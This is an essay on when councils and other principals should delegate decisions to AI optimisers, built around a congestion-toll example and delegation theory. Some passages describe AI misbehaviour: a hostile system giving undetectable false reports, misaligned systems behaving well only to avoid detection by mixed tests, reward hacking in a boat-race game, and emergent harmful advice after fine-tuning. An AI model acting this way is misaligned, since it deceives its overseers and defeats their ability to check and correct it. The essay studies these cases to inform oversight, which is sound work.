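# Delegating policy decisions to AI optimisers: who should decide?

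## What is handed over when a machine decides for someone?

To delegate a decision is to let someone else make it on one's behalf. Patients delegate to surgeons, shareholders to company directors, and legislatures to agencies. People also delegate to software. A driver who follows a navigation app lets a program pick the route, and on some American highways a program sets the fast-lane toll and adjusts it to traffic every few minutes. Whoever delegates hopes to gain speed or expertise but gives up some control over the outcome. How much control they give up, and over what, depends on which parts of the decision are delegated.

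### Principals, delegates and objectives

Most of the vocabulary comes from economics. In 1976 Michael Jensen and William Meckling defined an agency relationship as a contract in which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and hands over some authority to decide, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts. The principal is the person, group or institution on whose behalf someone decides. Computer scientists use "agent" for any AI system that acts with some independence, so "delegate" is a clearer name for whoever decides for the principal. Economists also use "agent" more loosely than lawyers do. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites a standard restatement of American agency law under which a company's directors are not strictly agents of its shareholders, although economists routinely treat them that way.

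An optimiser is a system that searches possible actions, or rules for choosing actions, for the one that scores best on some measure, called its objective. The objective includes the weights on competing aims, which set how much of one aim the system will give up for more of another.

"Policy" has two meanings here. In politics, a policy is a course of action that a public body adopts, such as charging drivers to enter the city centre. In machine learning, a policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation, such as raising the toll by fifty cents if it is eight in the morning and the lanes are slowing. Writers on road pricing use both meanings. *Resolving the Mobility-Equity-Emissions Trilemma* (Mulomba Mukendi, 2026) presents a tolling method as the answer to a "policy trilemma" that cities face, and later describes earlier work in which an algorithm learns "toll policies", meaning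 rules in the second sense.

### A council, a toll and four powers

Suppose that a city council wants to charge drivers for using busy roads and brings in an optimiser to price them. Road sensors feed it traffic counts, and every few minutes it can produce a new toll. The council cares about travel time, air quality and the cost to poor drivers. An optimiser needs these in a single number, for instance

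score(t) = w₁ · T(t) + w₂ · A(t) − w₃ · C(t)

where t is the toll, T the travel time that it saves, A the improvement in air quality, C the cost to poor drivers, and w₁, w₂ and w₃ the weights. The optimiser tries different values of t and keeps the one with the highest score.

A made-up example shows how the choice of toll depends on the weights. On suitable scales, a $4 toll gives T = 6, A = 2 and C = 2, while a $9 toll gives T = 10, A = 3 and C = 7. With w₁ and w₂ both set to 1, the $4 toll scores 8 − 2w₃ and the $9 toll scores 13 − 7w₃. The $9 toll therefore scores higher if w₃ is below 1, and the $4 toll if w₃ is above 1. Changing w₃ doesn't change the traffic under either toll, so better forecasting could not settle which toll is right.

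The arrangement involves four powers: advising on the toll, choosing it, choosing the weights, and ending the arrangement. The council can hand over any one of them and keep the rest.

Advice binds nobody. In Washington, D.C., the transport department published a study in 2026 that favoured a $10 charge for driving downtown on weekday mornings, and the mayor rejected it, as the trucking magazine Land Line reported in *Could D.C. be next?* (2026). Human analysts wrote that study, but an optimiser could hold the same position, proposing tolls that a council officer then posts or ignores. (An officer who posts every proposal unread has kept the right to decide and not much else.)

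Washington State lets an algorithm set tolls on the express lanes of Interstate 405 and State Route 167, near Seattle, but the legislature sets the goal. The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 47.56.880* directs the transport department to use the toll adjustments to try to keep average speeds in the lanes above 45 miles per hour for at least 90% of peak hours. A separate tolling authority sets the range, which has been $1 to $15 since March 2024, according to the Washington State Transportation Commission's *I-405 & SR 167 Express Toll Lanes Rates & Policies*. If the automatic system breaks down, a regulation, the Washington State Legislature's *WAC 468-270-077*, lets the department temporarily set tolls itself within the same range. The department also reports to the legislature every year.

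The algorithm picks a toll between $1 and $15, but people chose those limits and the 45 mph target speed. The public noticed that people had this discretion. Before the commission raised the maximum toll from $10 to $15, it received more than 5,000 emails, 4,200 of them opposed, according to The Daily Herald's *I-405 express lanes soon to become more expensive for commuters*.

Washington's algorithm has one target, speed in the express lanes. The imaginary council has three aims, and there is good evidence that progress on one does not always bring progress on the others. Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026) found in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* that New York's $9 charge raised speeds inside the toll zone by 11 percent but had little effect on air quality. *Learning to Incentivise* (2026) describes a simulated system that pays drivers to take other routes instead of tolling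 them. With an unlimited budget, it cut total travel time by 16 percent when set to minimise travel time. When set to minimise emissions, it cut carbon dioxide by 9 percent. Some mixtures of the two aims improved both, but choosing a mixture means deciding how much weight to give each aim.

An input that looks technical, such as the dollar value of a ton of carbon dioxide, can determine how much weight an optimiser gives one goal over others. Mulomba Mukendi estimated that dynamic tolls in a simulated city would avoid 743.5 tons of carbon dioxide. That reduction is worth about $38,000 at $51 a ton and about $156,000 at $210 a ton. An optimiser using the higher price would accept about four times as much cost elsewhere for the same reduction.

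The weight on poor drivers is the most contested. *Credit-Based vs. Discount-Based Congestion Pricing* (2026) records the complaint that express lanes are "elitist Lexus lanes" that speed up the rich and leave everyone else in slower traffic. But Cook and Li (2024), in *Value Pricing or Lexus Lanes?*, model drivers and the pricing algorithm and find that people who seldom pay the toll can still benefit from having the option on a day when they are late. Such research can show how large C is, but not how much it should count.

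A council could hand over only the weights. An optimiser might estimate them from surveys or from what residents pay to save ten minutes, and a human officer would then set tolls to match.

People can also give a machine the power to end the arrangement. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes automatic "circuit breakers" that cancel a delegate's permissions if its reputation score drops suddenly or monitoring software flags suspicious behaviour. Such a monitor could stop the tolling without ever choosing a toll. Conversely, a council could keep full control of the weights but sign a twenty-year contract with no exit clause.

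### What moves along with the task

Tomašev and colleagues argue that delegation divides up work and also assigns authority and responsibility, and with them accountability for the outcome. In the toll case, authority means that drivers owe whatever toll the sign shows. Responsibility is the duty to get the figure right, and accountability is having to answer for it when it is wrong.

A human toll manager can take on both the authority to set tolls and the responsibility for answering for them. A pricing program can take on the authority, since drivers have to pay the toll it sets, but questioning it at a hearing would reveal little and fining it would achieve nothing. The vendor, the transport department or the council therefore has to answer for its decisions. Tomašev and colleagues warn that without strict roles and limits, responsibility becomes so spread out that nobody can tell who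 holds it. They also want the strictness of the controls to depend on whether mistakes can be reversed. Toll mistakes are fairly reversible because the council can refund an overcharge, though it can't give back a shift that a driver lost by taking the slow road.

### Why anyone delegates

According to *Governing AI Agents*, people delegate when they lack the skill to do something themselves or when delegating is more efficient. For tolls, the clearest advantage is speed. Washington's price can change as often as every five minutes (Governing, *Washington’s $15 Tolls Hope to Reduce Traffic, Increase Revenue*), which is more often than any committee could meet. A machine can also handle more information. Mukendi's simulated city has 100 zones and moves in 15-minute steps, so deciding where to toll takes 9,600 decisions a day, each based on recent delays, the weather and the state of the road.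 In *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy says that people cannot react to very fast events or keep thousands of variables in mind. He adds that people accept machines' decisions as long as they match what people would choose with enough data, time and intelligence.

Consistency is another attraction. A fixed pricing rule charges every driver the same toll in the same traffic, while two officers might charge different amounts. A system that keeps learning is less consistent, since its rule in June may differ from its rule in March.

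A program can't take a bribe, but a haulage firm that would have bribed an official can still try to bribe the engineer who maintains the program, or feed the program false data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that an AI delegate may act on sources, such as a vendor's web page, that the principal never sees and would have rejected. Delegating to a program therefore guards against corruption only to the extent that its code and inputs are protected.

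### How an AI delegate differs from a human one

Employers manage human delegates largely through pay, promotion and the threat of dismissal. None of these would obviously work on a toll optimiser, and *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (2024) assumes that payment cannot motivate an AI system. But AI systems may have one advantage for the principal. Most people dislike work and will shirk if nobody is watching, whereas designers can in principle build AI systems without that tendency, as Hadfield and Koh (2025) observe in *An Economy of AI Agents*. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the principal's remaining controls are human review of the system's actions and limits built into the system itself. Giving the system more freedom reduces the need for review but lets more go wrong, a trade-off central to economic models of when to delegate.

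Writers disagree about how deep this difference goes. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) denies that artificial delegates need a separate theory, since each of their peculiarities can also appear in human experts or firms. It adds that the principal can also influence an AI system strongly by controlling its access to tools, computing power and deployment. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that controls on the humans behind AI systems will not be enough and that law will have to give the systems incentives directly. That would require separate, identifiable systems with stable and coherent goals. Hadfield and Koh cite recent work that casts doubt on whether today's language models have stable preferences, so the proposal depends on an assumption that nobody has yet established.

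*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) notes that one successful AI system can work in many jobs at once. If forty cities each hire a toll manager, some managers will overestimate how readily drivers switch to the bus and others will underestimate it, but if all forty license the same optimiser, they will share its error. Hadfield and Koh argue that, across the economy, mistakes by copies of one system do not cancel out.

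The most important difference is how much of the objective people write and how much the system learns. In the toll formula above, people write the weights, and the optimiser learns from data only how drivers respond to prices. If the council instead tells an assistant built on a large language model to keep traffic moving without being unfair to the poor, nobody has written down w₃. What the assistant uses in its place comes from training, first on predicting the next word in vast amounts of text and then on human ratings or a list of principles, and from the supplier's hidden instructions. Hadfield and Koh accept that such systems are optimisers but conclude that "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". They cite a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues in which a model, after being trained to write insecure code, advised a user with marital troubles to hire an assassin, which it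 had not done before that training.

Human delegates get incomplete instructions too. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the gap between an AI system's specified reward and what people actually value with the gaps in ordinary contracts, which cannot cover every contingency. When the delegate is a person, shared norms fill much of the gap. A toll manager told to keep the lanes fast would probably suspend the toll during a wildfire evacuation, even if the orders didn't mention wildfires, while an optimiser with the same orders might well charge the maximum.

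### The Asilomar principle

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, held a conference of AI researchers and industry figures at Asilomar in California. It produced 23 non-binding principles. Each had the support of at least 90 percent of participants, according to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). Principle 16 of the institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), "Human Control", states that "humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", in order "to accomplish human-chosen objectives".

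Under the principle, the machine can advise on the toll and choose the price, but humans must set the objective. They must also set the weights if those are part of the objective. A council that asked only for "good traffic" and left the optimiser to work out the rest could claim to have obeyed the wording. "Whether to delegate" plainly covers the decision to begin, but it covers the decision to stop only if the choice stays open afterwards, which the principle does not specify. It also does not specify which humans must decide, so an engineer at the toll company who typed in the weights would satisfy it.

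The psychologist Joshua Greene told Conn that it was unclear what would count as a violation, since people build AI systems and in some sense delegate everything the systems do. He took the principle to require that people knowingly choose which decisions machines make. That is easy enough for a walking robot that places its own feet, but for a flexible system with an open-ended task he asked, "how do you delegate anything without delegating everything?"

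A council that took the principle seriously would still have several questions to settle. When does it do better by letting the optimiser choose the toll, and what happens to an aim that the score leaves out? Should councillors, experts or residents set the weights, and can one optimiser serve residents who want different things? Do drivers who never agreed to the arrangement have a duty to pay? What have governments already handed to machines, and has an official's signature on each decision kept people in charge? Can the council take the power back after ten years, when its own toll staff are gone? Who should hold each of the four powers?

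## When is a principal better off letting the machine decide?

A council that lets an optimiser set the toll gets a better-informed price, but perhaps not the price it would have chosen with the same information. Whether the council is better off depends on how much information the optimiser has that the council lacks, and on how far the optimiser's objective differs from the council's. Economists have studied the same tradeoff between bosses and subordinates since the 1970s. In their standard model, which is simple enough to solve by hand, the principal usually does best by delegating within limits.

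### Four ways to set one toll

Let θ be the right toll for the coming hour, meaning the toll the council would pick if it could see the traffic. Suppose θ is equally likely to take any value between $0 and $10, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, so that 0.8 stands for $8. Only the delegate observes θ. If the posted toll is y, the council's loss is (y − θ)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The delegate prefers θ + b, where b is its bias. A bias of 0.2 means that it always prefers a toll $2 above the right one, perhaps because its vendor earns a share of the revenue or because its objective omits something the council cares about.

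If the council decides alone, its best choice is to post the average, $5. Its expected loss is then the variance of θ, which is 1/12, or about 0.083.

The council could instead ask for advice and keep the decision. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much a biased adviser reveals. Precise reports can't last, because if the council believed every figure, the delegate would add $2 to each. The council would learn to take $2 off, and the delegate would then add $4. The delegate can credibly give only a vague report that places θ in one of a few intervals. With b = 0.2, the most informative version has only two messages, "below $1" and "above $1", and the council responds to them with tolls of $0.50 and $5.50. The delegate has no reason to lie about which is true, because when the right toll is exactly $1 it wants $3, halfway between the two responses, so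 below $1 it prefers the lower toll and above $1 the higher. An interval of length ℓ adds ℓ³/12 to the loss, so the total is (0.1³ + 0.9³)/12, or about 0.061. Once the bias reaches 0.25, even two messages are no longer credible, and the council is back to guessing.

Under full delegation every toll is too high by b, so the loss is b². The last option is to let the delegate choose freely up to a cap. Economists call the permitted range a delegation set. The table gives the council's expected loss for three sizes of bias, with the cap at its best level, 1 − b.

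| Arrangement | b = 0.1 | b = 0.2 | b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council decides alone | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Council takes advice | 0.031 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| Full delegation | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.090 |
| Delegation up to a cap of 1 − b | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.054 |

With a bias of $2, the typical error (the square root of the loss) is $2.89 if the council decides alone and $1.71 if it lets the delegate choose any toll up to $8. With a bias of $3, deciding alone is better than delegating fully, but delegating with a $7 cap is still much better than either.

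The main result of *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) is that a principal prefers handing over control to asking for advice as long as the conflict of aims is not too large relative to the principal's own uncertainty. In the toll model, full delegation beats deciding alone whenever b² is below 1/12, which means a bias under about $2.89. It also beats advice whenever advice carries any information at all, because the adviser's vagueness does more damage than the delegate's bias. The expected loss is b² under delegation, compared with b² + 1/48 under advice with two messages. With more messages, the loss under advice includes a larger multiple of b².

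### Why a cap beats both extremes

Let the cap be c. The delegate posts θ + b until that figure reaches c, which happens when θ = c − b, and posts c for every higher θ. The council's expected loss is therefore

L(c) = b²(c − b) + ∫ (c − θ)² dθ, with θ running from c − b to 1,

which works out to b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3. Its derivative with respect to c is b² − (1 − c)². Setting this to zero gives c = 1 − b, and putting that back into L gives a loss of b² − (4/3)b³. (The derivative is also zero at c = 1 + b, but there the cap never binds and the loss is simply b².)

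Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, state the general condition that the cap should be the action the principal would choose if it knew only that the delegate had hit the cap. With a bias of $2 and a cap of $8, the delegate hits the cap whenever the right toll is above $6. Right tolls between $6 and $10 average $8, so the council would also choose $8.

If the council starts from full delegation, lowering the cap from $12 to $10 removes only tolls that are too high in all conditions, so the council gains without losing anything. Below $10, the cap sometimes forces the toll too low, and lowering it past $8 does more harm than good. If the council instead starts by posting $5 every hour, it can allow the delegate to go lower but not higher. The delegate will go lower only when the right toll is below $3, since it would otherwise choose $5 or more. Every cut it makes brings the toll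 closer to the right one, so the council can safely let a delegate biased towards high tolls lower them.

Capped delegation beats deciding alone for any bias below $5. At a bias of $5, the best cap has fallen to $5, and the delegate posts $5 every hour, as the council would have done alone.

Bengt Holmström posed this problem in 1977 and proved that an interval is the best delegation set in the uniform case, as Ball and Gao recount. He also showed that the delegate should get more discretion as its preferences come closer to the principal's, according to *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), a reading list on the subject. In *Optimal delegation* (2008), Alonso and Matouschek characterise the best set more generally and find that an interval remains optimal when preferences are sufficiently aligned. But if the bias changes sharply with conditions, the best set can consist of just two permitted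 actions, a result Ball and Gao credit to Melumad and Shibano.

A cap differs from a veto in when the council decides. The council fixes a cap before it sees a proposal and must then accept any toll below it. With a veto, it looks at each proposal and decides whether to fall back on a default toll. A delegate that accounts for this will shape its proposals to get past the council, so they carry less information about traffic. Dessein finds that keeping a veto typically leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict of aims is extreme. For the same reason, a council that sets a cap must be able to commit to accepting the tolls below it. If it sees a $6 toll, it can work out that the right one was $4 and will be tempted to lower it. Once the delegate accounts for that, its proposals are again only advice.

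Sometimes the principal can check results as well as restrict actions. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* describes a version in which the principal announces which proposals are eligible before the delegate searches through the options. For example, a council might accept any pricing plan that saves at least 1,000 hours of driving a day. This is a stronger control than a cap on the toll, but it requires someone who can measure the hours saved.

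Ball and Gao's own results concern a delegate that starts out ignorant and must spend effort or money to learn the state of the world. The effort is no obstacle for an optimiser, but its vendor might well be reluctant to pay for road sensors. A vendor without sensors, whose program aims for $2 more than the right toll, would post $7 all day. If the council forbids tolls close to $7 as well as very high ones, guessing becomes less attractive and the vendor has more reason to buy sensors. Ball and Gao show that when the bias is small, the best delegation set has such a gap around the delegate's favourite uninformed choice. They also find that under certain conditions on the cost of learning, a principal does better with a slightly biased delegate than with an unbiased one. The principal and a biased delegate prefer different uninformed choices, so the principal can make staying ignorant worse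 for the delegate while giving up less itself.

### How the model fares with a machine

The council in the model knows the bias exactly, which no real council will. A cap can still work well when the council's estimate is wrong. Suppose the council believes that the bias is $2 and sets the cap at $8, when the bias is really $3. Its loss is 0.057, barely above the 0.054 it would get with the right cap. If there is no bias, the unnecessary cap adds only 0.003 to the loss. At a true bias of $4, the loss is 0.088, slightly worse than guessing. But a cap does nothing if the council is wrong about the direction of the bias. If the delegate prefers tolls $2 too low, only a minimum toll would help. Washington's limits of $1 and $15 guard against bias in either direction.

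The model also assumes that the delegate has perfect information. If the delegate's data still leave a variance of v around the right toll, the expected loss from full delegation is b² + v, and delegating is better than deciding alone only if that sum is below 1/12. With a bias of $2, an optimiser would have to remove more than 48 percent of the council's uncertainty to meet that condition.

People shade their advice when they foresee how the council will respond, but a pricing program that just outputs the highest-scoring toll does not. If the program's proposals are always $2 too high and the council knows this, it can subtract $2 from each one and lose nothing, which is better than every arrangement in the table. Advice from a simple optimiser can therefore be worth more than advice from a clever human with the same bias. This advantage lasts only as long as the program isn't rewarded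 for the toll that is finally posted. A system that keeps learning from posted tolls, with revenue in its objective, could learn to propose tolls $4 too high even if nobody designed it to mislead.

### Delegating everything and delegating something

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the principal knows its delegate. The principal is unsure how accurate the delegate's beliefs are, how closely the delegate's values match its own, and which decisions and options the delegate has access to (its "reach"). The principal weighs these unknowns by expected payoff.

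They begin with a delegate that shares the principal's values and may only know more or less. When should the principal be willing to hand it any decision whatever? The answer, which Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021, is a condition called total trust. Take any quantity X, such as the hours that a $7 toll would save. Total trust means that whenever the principal learns that the delegate expects X to be at least t, the principal also expects X to be at least t:

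E[X | delegate's expectation of X ≥ t] ≥ t, for every X and every t.

The delegate doesn't have to be right every time. In one of the paper's examples, the principal thinks two possible states, a and b, are equally likely. The delegate assigns 80 percent probability to a when a is true, and 90 percent to b when b is true. A bet wins 1 for naming the correct state and loses 1 for naming the wrong one. The principal expects 0 from choosing alone and 1 from delegating, because the delegate always favours the true state. But total trust covers every quantity and every threshold, and people rarely have grounds to defer to anyone that much.

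The requirement is stricter when the principal and the delegate have different values. Herrmann and colleagues prove that a principal should delegate every problem only if, after learning exactly what the delegate believes and wants, the principal would rank all available acts as the delegate does. The proof shows that a single disagreement is enough to create a problem the principal should not delegate. Suppose that, even knowing the optimiser's beliefs and objective in full, the council would rather close the express lanes on icy mornings than charge $9, while the optimiser prefers the $9 toll. Then there is a decision problem with just those two options, relevant only on icy mornings, and the council loses by delegating it.

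Much of the theorem's strength depends on the word "every". It assumes a set of acts large enough that any two can be combined into a new problem, and nobody deliberately delegates such a broad set of decisions. But a general-purpose assistant may come close, because nobody lists in advance the problems it will face. The theorem thus provides a precise counterpart to Greene's worry about delegating anything to a flexible system without delegating everything.

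Delegating one class of problem requires far less. In the paper's example, a principal who gives rain a 50 percent chance is about to be offered a bet on it. The bet loses x if it stays dry and pays 1 − x if it rains. The delegate will put the chance of rain at either 60 or 40 percent. The principal thinks these estimates are much too timid, and believes that rain is certain when the delegate's estimate is 60 percent and impossible when it is 40. At x = 0.5, the principal expects to gain nothing by deciding alone, but expects the delegate to take the bet only when it will rain, earning 0.25 on average. The two do equally well for x below 0.4 or above 0.6, and the delegate does better in between, so the principal can safely delegate any bet of this kind. They can still disagree about a particular bet. If x is 0.9 and the delegate puts the chance at 60 percent, the principal would want to accept,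 but the delegate refuses. Refusing earns less than perfect play would, but no less than the principal would earn by deciding alone.

### Working the box examples

Herrmann and colleagues illustrate their framework with boxes that a principal may open or leave shut. They compare the principal and the delegate using a score built from losses and gains, but average payoff is a simpler and more reliable measure.

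In one example, a box holds −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, and leaving it shut pays 0. The principal would always open it and earn 2 on average. The delegate first learns one value that the box does not hold, but it overvalues opening by 4 half the time and undervalues it by 3 the other half. This gives twelve equally likely cases. In the six where the delegate overvalues opening, it always opens, and its payoffs total 12. In the six where it undervalues opening, it opens only if it has learned that the box does not hold −5, and its payoffs total 11. The delegate therefore averages 23/12, compared with 24/12 for the principal, so the principal should keep the decision.

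The paper also concludes that the principal should decide, but it overstates the margin. It gives scores of −11/12 for the delegate and −24/12 for the principal, where lower is better. The delegate's sum omits gains of 3 and 8 that appear in the appendix table. Including them brings the delegate's score to −22/12, just behind the principal's. An unbiased delegate with the same information would average −28/12. The information therefore improves the score by 4/12 and the bias worsens it by 6/12, so a slightly smaller bias could reverse the decision.

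A second example changes the delegate's attitude to risk. The box holds −400, 25, 100 or 225 dollars, and the principal would never open it, because the average is −$12.50. The delegate again rules out one value, judges outcomes by the square root of their size, and takes a $50 fee. The paper concludes that the principal should delegate. The payoffs in its own appendix point the other way. They add up to −$25 over twelve cases, an average loss of about $2, whereas a shut box costs nothing. The paper's favourable score of −700/12 matches the results before the fee. Without a fee the delegate would earn the principal about $23 per box, so the difference in values is tolerable and the price is not. (The appendix charges the fee only when the delegate opens the box. A fee for every case would make delegation worse still.)

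In the third example, the principal and delegate have the same beliefs and values, but the principal can open only three boxes, while the delegate can open those three and two more. The three shared boxes are worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average. Both would leave the third shut, so the principal averages (2 + 0 + 0)/3, or 0.67. The two extra boxes are worth 2.5 and 5, so the delegate averages 9.5/5, or 1.9. Delegating therefore nearly triples the principal's average.

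A toll optimiser that reprices every on-ramp every few minutes has this kind of reach, which increases both the value of a good delegate and the danger of a bad one. But if the two extra boxes had been bad ones that the delegate rightly left shut, its average would have dropped to 0.4, below the principal's, even though it made no wrong decisions. Herrmann and colleagues also point out that an AI system may have options that people lack, including sophisticated manipulation, and may get into situations that a person would never face.

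### A delegate that may be hostile

To work out expected payoffs, a principal needs some idea of what the delegate might want. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, consider a principal who knows only that an AI system is either perfectly aligned or intent on doing harm. In their medical example, treating a patient has a payoff of 1 if the patient benefits and −1 if not, and records show that 40 percent of patients benefit. Without the AI's help, the principal does best by treating nobody, for a payoff of 0.

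Now the AI system gets access to another trait that splits patients into groups of 40 and 60 percent, and reports how the trait relates to benefit. At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who benefit, the system reports this, and the payoff is 0.4. At worst, the same group benefits, but the system reports that nobody in it does and that two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60 percent is 40 percent, so the lie agrees with the records and checking against them cannot expose it. The doctors treat the larger group, none of whom benefits, and the payoff is −0.6. Someone choosing between full access and none should grant access only if they put more than 60 percent of the weight on the best case.

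As a safeguard, Fudenberg and Liang propose limiting how many people the system can affect. Suppose that only 25 percent of patients benefit, and that the system is given data on just one trait, which singles out 1 percent of them. It can't persuade anyone to treat the other 99 percent, because the records rule out benefit on that scale. At worst, it can get the 1 percent treated wrongly, and the most good it can do is equally small. This works like the cap on tolls, but it limits the number of cases instead of the size of the action. A council could do something similar by giving the optimiser control of only one on-ramp.

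The worst case here is very bad because it combines a hostile system with the facts it can most easily exploit. Principals who find that too pessimistic might prefer testing. Fudenberg and Liang describe 2024 work by Chen and colleagues in which the principal mixes tests with real tasks. The method depends on the AI being unable to tell them apart. If there are enough tests and the AI remembers its past imperfectly, a misaligned system either gives itself away or behaves well to avoid detection.

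### Letting authority follow the record

A council sets tolls repeatedly, so it doesn't have to get the delegation right the first time. Repetition can also make its promises more believable. In *Relational Delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2004) study a long-lived principal facing a succession of short-lived delegates. They find that when the delegate's bias is small, the best arrangement is threshold delegation, which leaves the delegate free up to a limit. A principal that will need many more delegates has a reason to keep its promises to the current one. A council whose software supplier releases a new version every year is in much the same position.

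The amount of authority can also change as evidence comes in. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes a formula that blends the AI system's recommendation with one from an established, independently checked procedure:

action taken = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation.

The weight α on the optimiser's proposal runs from 0 to 1. If the optimiser proposes a $9 toll, the old timetable sets $5 and α is 0.25, drivers pay $6. An algorithm raises α when the evidence supports the optimiser and lowers it when beliefs about current conditions are uncertain, change quickly or imply heavy losses. Because an optimiser can be confident and wrong, it is sensible that its stated confidence affects α only by changing something else in the calculation.

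Dixon tested the rule on simulated investment decisions with four kinds of AI system. The table shows the portfolio's average yearly growth over 500 runs.

| Simulated AI system | Reference procedure alone | AI alone | Dixon's blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistently bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fragile, then failing | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Very good throughout | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

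The blend works as insurance. With the fragile system, it limited the worst fall in the portfolio's value to 12.5 percent, against 34.8 percent for the AI system alone. With the very good system, it reduced annual growth by 2.8 points. In a separate comparison with five simpler rules, Dixon's came first in three of the four conditions. When the AI system was persistently bad, a rule that pulled every decision back towards the reference did slightly better. These rankings deserve some caution because Dixon scored all six rules on the single objective his own rule was built to maximise. On risk-adjusted returns, his rule only tied for first on average with one that trusts the AI system's stated confidence.

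Blending also requires decisions that come in degrees. A council choosing between a $5 and a $9 charge can compromise on $6, but there is no middle option when it decides whether to build a bridge. Somebody also has to keep the reference procedure running and up to date, which reduces the savings that made delegation attractive.

Herrmann and colleagues suggest a simpler way to learn, in which the principal sometimes decides and sometimes delegates, keeps track of the results and moves towards whichever does better. In their simulations, a standard trial-and-error algorithm settled on the right choice when payoffs did not vary much, but learning can be slow when they do. In the first box example, the principal's and the delegate's payoffs differ on average by only 1/12 per box, while single payoffs range from −5 to 8. Each of them would have to handle about 27,000 boxes before the gap was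 twice its standard error. A toll that changes every five minutes gives 288 decisions a day, so a council could collect that many in about three months for each side. It would take longer in practice because one toll resembles the next.

The council must also be able to tell a good result from a bad one. According to *Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026), an economic study of taxation when AI systems act for people, judging whether the user is better off requires knowing what the system did, what the user wanted and what else was possible. A log of posted tolls shows only what the system did.

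Slow learning does little harm when each mistake is small, but trial and error can easily miss the risk of a rare disaster. A delegate that ruins its principal once in 10,000 decisions has a 90 percent chance of getting through the first 1,000 without doing so. Herrmann and colleagues accept that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise, and they recommend working out the expected payoff beforehand for decisions that are large or happen only once. The principal then has to estimate the delegate's accuracy, values and reach with little or no record to go on. Limits on what the delegate may do therefore matter most for these decisions, even though experience is least helpful in setting them.

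## What goes wrong when the machine's objective leaves something out?

A delegate can be biased without being selfish. If a pricing program's score counts speed and leaves out clean air, the program will post tolls that the council would reject. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, treats an AI delegate as having no welfare of its own. The agency cost is then the gap

D = U − W

where U is the delegate's objective and W is the principal's welfare, both measured on the same scale. A human manager who pads the toll to earn a bonus at least enjoys the bonus. With a program, the gap can be just as wide although the delegate gains nothing.

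### Why no instruction covers every case

A complete contract would specify what the delegate earns for every action in every possible situation. People almost never write one, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* lists the reasons. Nobody can think of every contingency, drafting terms for unlikely ones costs too much, and courts can't enforce terms that depend on facts they can't check. Even a simple order for 100 pounds of peas by Tuesday is incomplete if it doesn't specify what happens when a hurricane destroys the crop. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate once they know more.

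Designers of AI systems write incomplete objectives because they overlook side effects, stop adding detail when it gets too expensive, and leave out aims that no known method can teach a system. OpenAI once rewarded a program for scoring points in a boat-racing video game, and the program learned to circle the targets that earned points without finishing the race. The paper concludes that faulty objectives are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should plan for them.

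Somebody still has to decide what happens in the cases left out. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, distinguish specific rights, which a contract lists, from residual rights, which cover everything else. In their example, a publisher hires a printer to produce a fixed number of copies of a book. If the publisher later wants another print run and the contract doesn't mention one, the owner of the press decides whether to print it. This power is residual control, and Grossman and Hart treat owning an asset as having residual control over it.

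Suppose the council's contract with a toll vendor doesn't mention driverless taxis, and five years later hundreds of them circle the centre empty. If the vendor owns the pricing software, it decides whether to add a charge for empty cars and can demand a fee for doing so. If the council owns the software, it can order the change. But a vendor that expects such orders has less reason to invest in better software, because the council could use its control to keep the gains. Grossman and Hart conclude that one side should buy the other's assets only if the buyer's work gains more from control than the seller's work loses.

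Whoever owns the software, the program will post a toll for empty taxis at 8:05 tomorrow morning using whatever score it already has, before the owner knows that the objective leaves them out. Residual control is therefore only as useful as the owner's ability to notice the gap and step in.

### What fills the gaps when the delegate is human

Suppose a robot is rewarded for each box it carries across a room. The room was empty during training, but now a vase stands in the way. The robot knocks it over because its objective doesn't include vases. A human mover would walk around the vase even if the contract didn't mention it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* attributes this difference to the contract's legal and social setting. The mover may have to pay for the vase, may lose the job or a good reputation, and would probably feel ashamed. Both sides know that courts and shared norms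 add implied terms to the contract.

A general instruction to avoid side effects would not be enough. If the boxes hold medical equipment for trauma patients, the mover should probably let the vase break to save time, but perhaps not if the patients hold the vase sacred. The paper therefore proposes systems that predict whether a community would condemn an action and count that condemnation as a loss. Today's language models can probably make many such predictions, since they have learned from vast amounts of text in which people judge one another. Whether a prediction changes what a model does depends on its training.

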